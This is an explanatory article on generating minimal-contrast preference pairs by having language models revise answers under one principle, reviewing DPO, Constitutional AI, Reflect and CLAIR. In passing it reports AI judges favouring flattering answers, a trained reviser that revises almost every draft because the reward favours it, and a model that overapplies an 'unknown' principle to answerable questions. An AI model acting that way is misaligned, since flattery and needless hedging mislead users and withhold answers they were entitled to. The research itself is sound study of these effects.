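# Generating minimal-contrast AI responses by targeted language model revision

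## What a minimal-contrast pair of answers is

A minimal-contrast pair is two answers to the same prompt that differ in one chosen respect and otherwise match as closely as possible. Researchers use such pairs to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots. One way to make a pair is to have a language model, the *reviser*, edit an existing answer, the *source answer*. The reviser changes the answer just enough to make it follow a single *principle* (a *complying edit*) or break it (a *violating edit*). A principle is one sentence stating how an AI should answer, such as "The AI should say when it is unsure."

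Pairs matter because much of the training that shapes a chatbot's behaviour relies on comparing answers. A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking one as preferred. The label can come from a person or from a *judge*, a language model that compares or scores answers. Most of the difficulty in learning from these pairs arises because the label is a single bit of information about two whole texts.

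### What a preference leaves open

Two answers written independently differ in many ways at once. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a preferred answer that cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is longer than the rejected one. The label alone doesn't show whether training should reinforce the citations, the clarity or the length, a problem the paper calls attribution ambiguity. In an example from *JudgeProfile* (2026) that is closer to the principle about uncertainty, one answer gives more concrete detail and the other expresses more doubt. Two judges may disagree on that pair because they perceive the answers differently, or because they perceive the same differences but weigh them differently. A developer who wants a model to admit doubt learns little from the verdict, because the answers differ in both detail and doubt.

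Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not necessarily help. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) studied the effect on *reward models*, which learn from preference pairs to give any answer a numerical score. They used a public dataset, UltraFeedback, and took each answer's scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They chose the winner of each pair by a fixed weighting of the two scores, one quarter for truthfulness and three quarters for instruction following, then trained reward models on the resulting labels without showing them the scores. They varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training pairs.

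On test answers for which the two scores ran in opposite directions, the reward model picked the right winner 64.5% of the time when the scores were uncorrelated in training. With a training correlation of 0.9, its accuracy fell to 57.8%, where chance is 50%. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy barely changed (69.3% against 67.6%), so a developer who tested only on those pairs would hardly have noticed the problem. The correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Unlimited data would in principle separate the two scores unless they were perfectly correlated, but for real datasets Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs with deliberately controlled attributes.

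A general list of what people like would not solve the problem either, because preferences differ between datasets. Movva et al. analysed seven preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?* and found that Reddit users favour informality and jokes, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM, two datasets of conversations with chatbots, dislike them.

### What training does with a pair

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and a gap of zero gives even odds. A developer can fit a reward model to this formula and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference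 Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other by minimising this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(x,y_w)-\log\rho(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the other ("losing") one.
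- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples and $N$ is their number, so the sum divided by $N$ is an average over the dataset.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this training began.
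- $\rho(x,y)$ is the ratio of the two, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference model. A larger value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the start it equals 1 for both answers, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log\tfrac{1}{2})$, about 0.14, and the loss drops to about 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues show that pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its parameters.

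The formula has no term for the reason an answer was preferred, so a model can lower its loss by learning any feature that separates the preferred answers from the others. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, conclude that the two answers should differ in as few ways as possible. The arithmetic partly supports this. A language model computes the probability of each word from the words before it, so if two answers share their opening words, the probabilities of those words cancel exactly. After the first difference, even identical words may not cancel, because they follow different text.

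### The counterfactual answer

The *target attribute* is the property of an answer that the principle is about and that the edit is meant to change. The ideal partner for a source answer is its *counterfactual answer*, which has a different value of the target attribute and is otherwise identical. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under a different treatment. In its notation, $Y(1)$ is the response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ is the response without it. For example, a helpful answer and its unhelpful counterfactual would share their style, sentiment and topic. A dataset generally contains only one of the two responses, so a reviser has to write the other, and the edit may not produce the exact counterfactual.

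Such pairs would suit a public consultation in which participants vote on short statements about how AI should behave and the organisers pass on those with wide support. Participants who endorse "The AI should say when it is unsure" have not endorsed longer answers or a warmer tone, and a clean pair lets a developer train or test a model on the statement alone. The nearest existing parallel is in law. Wang and colleagues derived 6,000 preference pairs from about 2,000 Chinese statutory provisions, though they selected among separately generated answers instead of editing them.

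Editing one answer to produce the other is the more direct way to make a pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues have the model in training write the losing answer and a stronger model revise it into the winning one. In the usual procedure, a judge picks the better of two separate answers. In *PrefPalette* (2025), a large model writes variants of a text that are meant to differ only in the level of one attribute. In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply targeted repair to Chinese emotional-support dialogues. They keep a flawed reply as the rejected answer and rewrite it to fix the flaw, keeping the conversation so far and the current stage of support the same. The rejected replies average 46 characters and the repaired ones 44, so average length, at least, barely changed.

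### Required and collateral changes

An invented example shows what can go right and wrong in an edit. Someone asks a chatbot, "Will an accounting degree still lead to a job in ten years?" The principle is "The AI should say when it is unsure."

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer | "Yes. Firms will still need accountants in ten years, so the degree will lead to a job." | 17 |
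| Clean edit | "Probably. Firms will likely still need accountants in ten years, so the degree should lead to a job." | 18 |
| Over-edited version | "What a thoughtful question! Probably. Firms will likely still need accountants in ten years, so the degree should lead to a job. Before you enrol, it is worth talking your plans through with a career adviser." | 36 |

The source answer breaks the principle if we assume, fairly, that the chatbot has no special knowledge of the job market ten years from now. The clean edit replaces "Yes" with "Probably", adds "likely", and changes the second "will" to "should". Both answers give the same reason for expecting the job, which is that firms need accountants.

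These are *required changes*, differences without which the answer could not follow the principle. The principle requires the answer to express doubt about the forecast but doesn't specify the wording, so "I think so, but I'm not certain" would have worked as well as "Probably". Changing only the first word would be a smaller edit, but it might not follow the principle, because "Probably" would then come before two flat assertions and a reader could reasonably wonder whether the chatbot was unsure.

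The over-edited version contains every word of the clean edit, so it follows the principle equally well, but it also adds eighteen words that the principle doesn't call for. Any difference beyond the required ones is a *collateral change*. This version has several, since it adds a compliment, doubles the length, and makes a recommendation that wasn't in the source. A judge that checked only for expressed uncertainty would pass both edits.

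If a judge prefers the over-edited accounting answer to the source answer, either the added doubt or the added compliment may be the reason. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to magnify one feature at a time, and compared judges' choices with people's. The judges, three leading commercial models of early 2025, chose the more flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, while human raters chose it in about 50%. A preference for the over-edited answer would therefore be weak evidence that the judge values candour about uncertainty.

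This problem remains if a developer skips the judge and marks the edited answer as preferred because it follows the principle. The DPO loss then favours the whole edited text, including the compliment. If the reviser adds a compliment to most of its edits, the trained model can lower its loss by learning to flatter.

### When "change nothing else" is impossible

Reber and colleagues give an example of a rewriting instruction: "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." The clean accounting edit nearly meets that standard, but it adds a word. Other principles require much more added text. "The AI should give the main argument against its own advice" takes at least another clause, and a reviser that had to keep the original length would have to cut something else, which would itself be a collateral change. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly observe that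 a complete answer often requires elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. If a principle requires completeness, some extra length is a required change, and only the excess counts as collateral.

Tone is a harder case because, when the principle concerns uncertainty, changing the tone also changes the claim. The rewriting prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells a model to add hedging words to an answer while preserving its meaning, on the ground that only the tone changes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also treats hedged, neutral and confident wording as tones of the same text. It creates the versions by swapping markers such as "might" and "definitely", and checks that the swaps do not introduce a difference in length. These edits are about as clean as possible, but they may not preserve the meaning. "The degree will lead to a job"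 and "the degree should lead to a job" are different forecasts, and a student about to borrow money for tuition might act differently on them.

That edit also changes how people receive the answer. In one experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers hedged exactly the turns that were objectively wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their apparent confidence dropped by 50 points. Similarly, in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators gave a plain statement an average confidence of about 78 out of 100, and gave 55 to one containing "If I recall correctly, it might have been". The two sentences concern different facts, so the gap is only illustrative. Still, a person who compares the clean accounting edit with its source may well find the edit less assured and like it less for that,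 and a reviser can't remove this effect without removing the doubt.

Whether a change is required or collateral depends on the principle. Under the principle "The AI should refer people to a human expert for major decisions", the sentence about the career adviser would be the required change and "Probably" would be collateral. A vague principle makes the two hard to tell apart. Reber and colleagues compare two instructions for the attribute "helpfulness". One is to make the response more helpful, and the other adds that the reviser should provide relevant information or clarification. Someone could reasonably count three new sentences of background as collateral under the first instruction, but they are the required change under the second.

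## Critique and revision under one principle

A developer who wants to edit an answer so that it complies with a principle can ask a model for the revision directly, or can first have a model critique the original answer. The second approach, critique and revision, is the core of Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. Later methods that turn edits into preference pairs build on it. Anthropic's researchers designed it to produce better answers, not to keep the edits small.

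### The Constitutional AI loop

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a chatbot that would turn down harmful requests and explain its objections, without having people label harmful answers. They began with a model that had learned only to be helpful and so tended to comply with such requests. The same model wrote the answers, the critiques and the revisions:

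1. The model answers a prompt that a crowdworker or another model wrote to provoke harmful content.
2. The researchers' program draws one principle at random from a list of 16.
3. The model receives a request to criticise its answer under that principle, and writes a critique.
4. The model receives a matching request to revise the answer, and writes a revision.
5. The revision replaces the source answer, and the loop returns to step 2.

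Bai and colleagues ran the loop four times for each of 182,831 prompts. Each of their principles is the pair of requests in steps 3 and 4, and it can be very broad. In their main example, the critique request lists seven kinds of fault, from racism to illegality, and the revision request is to remove "any and all" such content. An edit under that principle could change many properties of an answer and still count as a success.

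In the same example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The critique is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revision advises against hacking and gives those two reasons. The longest phrase the two answers share is "your neighbor's wifi". The revision had to drop the app to be harmless. Giving reasons serves a different aim, since Bai and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its refusals. A model trained on this pair could learn to refuse, to explain or to warn about the law.

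Bai and colleagues scored the answers after each revision, using reward models trained on human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision and helpfulness scores fell. They warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. When they read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while the benefit of later ones was harder to see. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable, because an answer that no longer explains how to break into a network is less useful to the person who asked. The scores don't show whether the revisions also removed harmless help.

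The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues still favoured using more principles because they expected this to make the revisions more varied. Variety is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model tries different answers and learns from their scores.

Varying the principle is a drawback when the goal is a minimal-contrast pair. Four independent draws from 16 principles are all different about two thirds of the time ($16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13 / 16^4 \approx 0.67$) and all the same only once in 4,096 runs. Many of the 16 overlap, but the fourth revision will usually still combine the effects of several requests, so comparing it with the source answer would reveal little about any one of them. A developer who wants a clean pair should use one principle and stop after the first revision. Judging by what Bai and colleagues saw, this would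 sacrifice little.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was needed by having models of different sizes revise their answers without one. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher on harmlessness. For large models, up to 52 billion parameters, they scored only very slightly higher. The largest model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the source answers. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. The models used for revision in 2026 are far more capable than these, so if the trend has held, a critique now does little to help an edit reach its target.

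### Using both versions as a pair

In the first training stage of Constitutional AI, the model learned to imitate revised answers. In the second, a judge compared two fresh answers under a randomly drawn principle. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) instead formed preference pairs without a judge's comparison. They marked the revision as preferred and the source answer as rejected, then trained on the pair with DPO. They mention that Hugging Face was using such pairs at about the same time. They argue that the revision step gives a developer some control over how the two answers differ.

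They tested it on the narrow behaviour of avoiding a subject when told to. For example, a chatbot that helps British students apply to British universities might be told not to discuss American ones. Models often failed at this, and naming the forbidden subject could make them more likely to bring it up, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

To build the training data, the researchers had GPT-4 propose everyday topics and then about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas, which they checked by hand. For each pair, the open model StableBeluga2-70B planned and wrote a conversation that began with the permitted subject and drifted until the chatbot mentioned the forbidden one. The same model then criticised the chatbot's last turn and rewrote it to remove the forbidden subject and return to the permitted one, leaving the earlier turns unchanged.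 The researchers had to hide the conversation plan from the model during revision, because when it saw the plan it tended to leave the forbidden subject in.

They discarded a conversation if any of these conditions held:

- The chatbot mentioned the forbidden subject before its last turn.
- The last turn did not mention it before the revision.
- The last turn still mentioned it after the revision.

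Any set of minimal-contrast pairs needs the last two checks, which confirm that the source answer breaks the principle and that the edited one follows it. To detect mentions, the researchers used two measures of spelling difference and one of meaning. For the measure of meaning, a small language model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers set a threshold of 0.8 after finding that it improved the data without discarding too much.

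That threshold applies to the similarity between the chatbot's last turn and the forbidden subject. The filter never compares the source answer with the revision, so it does not limit the size of the edit. A revision that replaced every word and changed the tone would pass as long as it avoided the subject.

Castricato and colleagues used the final dataset of 162,000 conversations to train two versions of an open model, OpenHermes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to leave the model's other behaviour alone, so they set $\beta$, the constant in the DPO loss that holds a model near its starting point, to a fairly high 0.5. Doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other then lowers the loss to about 0.41, compared with 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1. With the higher value, a small shift in probabilities therefore achieves much of the available reduction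 in loss, which leaves less to gain from further shifts.

The researchers tested the models on subjects that did not appear in training, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer mentioned the forbidden subject. In a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4 agreed with one researcher on 98.5% and with another on 94.5%.

| Model | Mention rate without the instruction | Mention rate with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
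| OpenHermes 7B | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Before training, the instruction did not help either version of OpenHermes. After training, it halved the 7B model's mention rate, cut the 13B model's by slightly more, and brought the 13B model close to GPT-4. Without the instruction, the trained models mentioned subjects such as Adidas or American universities as often as before, so on this measure the effect was well targeted.

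The evidence is weaker on whether training changed anything else. When not told to avoid a subject, all six models, including GPT-4, mention it at nearly the same rate, which Castricato and colleagues attribute to the make-up of the test conversations. Since this rate hardly varies between such different models, it probably wouldn't reveal a modest side effect. Scores on general benchmarks moved little, although the 13B model dropped from 6.28 to 6.09 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. One output they quote as a graceful redirection begins "I am sorry, but I am not an expert in photography". Counting mentions doesn't detect the apology or the claim of ignorance, neither of which is needed to avoid a subject.

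It is also unclear how much the edits contributed to the targeting. Training was meant to teach the model to avoid whichever subject the instruction named, and this conditional task alone could explain why behaviour without the instruction stayed the same. A comparison with pairs of independently written answers to the same conversations would have helped separate the two explanations, but the experiment's baselines were other models and prompting methods.

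### Deciding whether to revise

Constitutional AI revises every answer, including those that were already fine. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the revision. The method needs no training and runs while the chatbot is in use. The model drafts an answer with the whole list of principles in its prompt, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If every rating is 3 or higher, the user gets the draft. Otherwise, the model writes a critique and a revision in a single pass, concentrating on the principles with low ratings.

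The prompt for that pass contains three safeguards. The model must consider the draft's strengths as well as its weaknesses, make improvements "without over-correcting or losing the response's core value", and ensure that the critique does not compromise the original's strengths. None of these is as strict as an instruction to copy all uncorrected text.

Bell and colleagues tested Reflect on three models with two lists of deliberately unusual principles, such as using gentle humour or mentioning major events in US history. GPT-4.1 rated each answer on each principle, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The violation rate fell in all six combinations of model and list. The largest drop was from 47.3% to 13.3%, for Claude Haiku 3.5, and the smallest was from 4.0% to 2.9%, for Mistral 7B. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 gives higher ratings to answers that explicitly mention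 each principle. If so, answers score higher for a collateral change, since an answer can use gentle humour without mentioning it.

They also compared Reflect with an adapted version of Self-Refine, an older loop that critiques every draft before deciding whether to revise. On the list of principles that includes gentle humour, one cycle of Self-Refine left fewer violations than Reflect (1.8% against 3.5%). On a list with only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the drafts seldom violated, the rate was 0.27% for the drafts, 0.20% after Reflect and 0.60% after one cycle of Self-Refine. This is what one would expect if unnecessary revision does damage, but if the test covered 500 answers and three principles, the rates correspond to only 4, 3 and 9 violations.

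Like the method of Castricato and colleagues, Reflect produces pairs of a draft and its revision, but DPO on these pairs barely changed the model's score. Bell and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Mini without any principles in its prompt, and it averaged 1.68 out of 5 before DPO on 1,364 pairs and 1.70 after. A copy trained to imitate only the revised answers averaged 4.60.

A likely reason is that the model was given the principles before it wrote the drafts. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini's drafts already averaged 4.55 on the same list of principles, and Reflect raised the average only to 4.65. Both answers in a typical pair therefore probably had most of what the model's answers lack without the principles. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, whereas imitating the revised answers teaches everything they contain. The training settings also differed, with a much lower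 learning-rate multiplier for DPO, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation. It does suggest that an answer should clearly lack the target attribute before it is edited to comply. Castricato and colleagues made sure of this by writing conversations meant to break the rule and filtering out those that didn't.

### Training a model to revise itself

In a follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out the whole process in one response. They replaced the ratings with an explicit decision, in which the model briefly considers which principles the draft could serve better, then writes KEEP or REVISE. It should choose KEEP if the draft is adequate or its remaining problems are too minor to matter. The critique prompt retains the earlier safeguards.

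In training, five open models first imitated examples written largely by GPT-4.1, two thirds of which ended in a revision. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them when a judge preferred the revision to the draft, and when it preferred the draft to the untrained model's answer. On principles not seen in training, the trained models beat the same models with the principles in their prompts in 82.5 to 94.7% of comparisons. They beat the new version of prompted Reflect, which has the explicit decision, in 66.8 to 86.9%. Human raters also generally preferred the trained models' answers, though their preference over prompted Reflect was smaller than the judge's.

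After training, however, the models rarely kept a draft. Averaged over four models, prompted Reflect revised 57.2% of drafts and the trained models revised 96.7%. The largest increase was for Qwen 3.8 27B, from 21% to 100%. Many of the test prompts were designed to provoke violations, so frequent revision may sometimes have been justified, but the reward also encouraged it. A revision that beat the draft gained points, one that lost to it lost points up to a set limit, and KEEP scored zero on this component. If $p$ is the chance that the revision wins, $q$ the chance that it loses and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty, revising scores $p - \lambda q$ on average. Revising therefore scores better than keeping whenever $p$ exceeds $\lambda q$, even if the draft was already good enough. The reward included a mild penalty for length, but no part of it depended on how much of the draft survived.

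Results on BBQ, a test of social bias, suggest that a model can apply a principle too broadly. The text identifies the right person in only half of the test's questions, and "unknown" is the correct answer to the rest. Bell and colleagues gave the model four principles against stereotyping, including one to answer "unknown" when the context leaves the matter open. On the questions with a definite answer, the untrained model was right 48.8% of the time and the trained one 5.4%. The trained model had extended the "unknown" principle to questions that the text did answer. If a reviser did the same with "The AI should say when it is unsure", it would add doubt to plain facts, and the resulting pairs would teach a model to hedge everything.

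### Whether a critique narrows an edit

In principle, a critique could make an edit smaller by showing the reviser where the fault is. For example, the answer about the accounting degree stated that the degree would lead to a job in ten years. If the only criticism is that the answer presents a forecast as certain, the reviser could change "Yes" to "Probably", soften the verbs and leave the rest alone. But the critique might also include the points that the answer ignores automation and never asks about the student's interests. Both points are sensible but unrelated to admitting uncertainty, and a reviser that acted on them would make collateral changes.

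The best evidence that critiques help is the finding by Bai and colleagues that critiques improved the revisions of small models. But they measured harmlessness, and a revision can become less harmful by changing more of the answer as easily as by changing the right part. They also found that large models often overstated an answer's faults, which suggests that critiques may lead to larger edits, because an exaggerated critique gives the reviser more to fix.

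Bell and colleagues found more direct evidence that critiques stray from the principle. When they first ran Self-Refine without changes, its feedback sometimes addressed general qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of the principles on their list, and they had to rewrite the prompts to keep it on topic. Their list was full of unfamiliar principles. A single familiar one may be easier to stick to, but a model that has learned to value helpfulness could still criticize an answer for being too brief.

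Even a critique that stays on the subject can lead to a large edit. In a worked example in the Reflect prompt, the principle is to mention an animal, and the source answer is one 16-word sentence about why people sleep. The critique proposes a comparison with a hibernating bear. The revision keeps the original sentence word for word, makes the comparison, and adds a sentence about animals in general, for a total of 61 words. The prompt therefore gives every reviser an example to follow that is nearly four times as long as its source.

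Bell and colleagues print three complete runs from their experiments that show the opposite problem, with each revision losing material that was not faulted in the critique. In one, a parent wants to motivate a child to do chores, and the draft is rated low only on the principle about US history. The revision brings in the Great Depression but deletes the advice that every child is different and that the family should experiment, which was cited in the draft's favour on two other principles in the self-evaluation. In another, the only low rating is for local resources, and the critique includes an instruction to keep the "strong educational content" of an answer about taking notes. The revision replaces much of that content with referrals to campus services. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, but in all three the prompt included a warning against over-correcting.

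As a rough summary of the whole test set, the table shows the average length of answers in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The models had not seen the test principles in training. The first column approximates the length of the drafts that prompted Reflect starts from.

| Model | Untrained model with principles | Prompted Reflect | Reflect-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 178 | 229 | 381 |
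| Olmo 3.1 32B | 154 | 172 | 425 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 714 | 710 | 1,319 |
| Mistral 7B | 318 | 330 | 500 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 84 | 145 | 255 |

Prompted critique and revision does not always make answers longer. Mistral revised nearly all of its drafts, but their average length rose by only 12 tokens, while Tulu's answers grew by almost three quarters. Revisions can delete text as well as add it, so much of the text may have been replaced even when the average length barely changed.

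The trained models wrote much longer answers in every case, and frequent revision can't be the whole reason, because Mistral revised equally often with and without training. Some of the extra length may be necessary, since the trained models more often offered an alternative that followed from the principles when they refused a request. Length also doesn't fully explain their success with the judge. When both methods revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the other, Mistral and Tulu still won about three quarters of comparisons, though Olmo 3 7B won only 45%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But the extra text is a problem for someone making pairs whether or not it affects the judge, because DPO trains on the whole answer.

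On balance, this evidence suggests that an open-ended critique is more likely to widen an edit than to narrow it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Reflect experiments used lists of principles and always included a critique, while Bai and colleagues tested revision without one but scored it only for harmlessness. The missing experiment would have the same reviser edit the same source answers under one principle, with and without a critique, and compare how often the edits succeed and how much of each source answer survives.

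Until someone runs it, asking a capable reviser directly for the edit is a reasonable default when the principle is simple. When a fault is harder to locate, a developer could have the critique only quote the words that break the principle, or base the request on the reasons people gave for endorsing the principle. For the accounting answer, a critique that only quotes would list "Yes" and the two uses of "will", the words that the clean edit replaced or softened.

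## Minimal improvement as training data

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a method for turning small improvements into preference pairs. Unlike Constitutional AI and Reflect, CLAIR requires the reviser to copy the parts of an answer that need no correction. The researchers compared a model trained on these pairs with copies of the same model trained on freely written answers to the same prompts. The edited pairs gave the best result on their main test, but the size of the benefit depended on the training objective and the version of the test.

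### How CLAIR makes a pair

In the experiments, the model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It wrote the source answers, which became the rejected ones, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo revised them into the preferred ones. The prompt casts the reviser as a teacher who has to "minimally improve a student's answer" and sets these rules:

- Make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging.
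- Copy every part that needs no correction.
- Do not hint in the new answer that it is a revision.
- Reason step by step about what to improve before writing it.

The ban on hints matters because a remark about the correction would be a collateral change, and a model trained on such remarks could learn to mention corrections that no user had asked for. The reasoning step acts as a short critique, which may widen the edit for the reasons given in the previous section. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not try the prompt without the reasoning step.

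They discarded revisions in the wrong format and revisions that changed the length of the source answer too much, which mostly happened when the reviser had misunderstood the task. About 29,000 pairs remained from 32,000 prompts. Unlike Castricato and colleagues' filter, this one compares the two answers with each other, but only by length, so a revision that replaced every sentence with one of similar length would pass.

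One printed example shows how much the rules allow. A user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. The source answer gives the number of restaurants in Paris as two and, a few lines later, as three. The revision corrects the first number, but it also drops a closing question, adds a percentage, and mentions the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The text grows from about 140 words to about 170, although changing one digit would have fixed the error. Under a prompt for clarity, correctness and engagement, it is hard to call any of these additions unintended side effects.

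CLAIR also assumes that the revision is better than its source, and no judge checks this. This is risky when a model revises its own work under a vague instruction. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the open model Yi-34B-Chat to improve its own answers and marked the new versions as preferred. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with that label 55.5% of the time, and a reward model called PairRM agreed 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. When the preferred answer came from a larger model than the rejected one, agreement was 88% for GPT-4 and 73% for PairRM. CLAIR's stronger reviser makes its labels safer. Revising for a single principle would also make them easier to verify, because a judge could check each answer for compliance instead of overall quality.

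### How similar the two answers are

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same prompts, which they drew from UltraFeedback:

- **Same model, judged:** Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one.
- **Other models, judged:** Both answers and the verdict came from UltraFeedback. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers.
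- **Stronger model, unrevised:** Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the rejected answer, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred one from scratch.

The table gives the average Jaccard similarity and average edit distance for each dataset. Jaccard similarity is the percentage of the tokens in either answer that occur in both. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

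| Preference pairs | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| Same model, judged | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Other models, judged | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger model, unrevised | 24.35 | 1,607 |

CLAIR's pairs are the most similar on both measures. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe the margin as wide, which is fair for the last two rows but not for the second. Two separate attempts by the same model are nearly as similar to each other as a source answer and its "minimal" revision, with an edit distance only about 14% greater.

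In absolute terms, the clean edit to the accounting answer changed about 20 characters, while the average CLAIR edit changed about 1,100, or well over a hundred words. The comparison is rough because CLAIR's answers are much longer, but its average pair shares fewer than half its tokens, which is more than a light correction. The reviser evidently had a lot of freedom despite the instruction to copy everything else, perhaps because nearly any sentence can be made clearer or more engaging.

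### What the model learned from the pairs

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, a paired form of the existing KTO objective, and two versions of their own method, *anchored preference optimization* (APO). APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. APO-down lowers both, but lowers that of the rejected answer more.

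Each run went through the data 18 times, and the researchers saved and tested a copy of the model after each pass. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which models rank in nearly the same order as they do in human votes. The table shows how many percentage points each run's best copy gained on the June and August versions of the test. The untrained model scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

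| Preference pairs | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Same model, judged | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Other models, judged | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| Stronger model, unrevised | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

Training on CLAIR pairs with APO-zero produced the largest gain in the study, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. Training on the same pairs with DPO raised the score by only 0.55 points on the June questions, far less than training on the judged pairs from the same model. On the August questions, however, DPO came within a point of APO-zero, so the choice of objective may have mattered little there.

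The last row of the table is the most informative because its dataset differs from the first mainly in whether GPT-4 Turbo edited existing answers or wrote new ones. In both datasets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers and the small model wrote the rejected ones. Training on the new answers made the model worse with either objective in the table, so a strong author is not all that matters.

Supervised fine-tuning gave the opposite result. Training on the unrevised answers gained 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August, compared with 0.65 and 2.70 for the CLAIR revisions. The unrevised answers were good examples to imitate, arguably better than the revisions, and did harm only when the model learned from the contrast with its own answers. This supports D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' view that a freely written answer differs from the rejected one in many irrelevant ways, and that a model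 trained on the pair learns from all of them.

The control doesn't show which differences were irrelevant. The prompts also differed, since only the reviser was told to reason first and to aim for clarity, correctness and engagement. The control also doesn't separate the effect of having fewer differences from the effect of having better ones. An experiment would separate the two if it held the improvement constant and added irrelevant rewording to half the pairs.

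### How far the results reach

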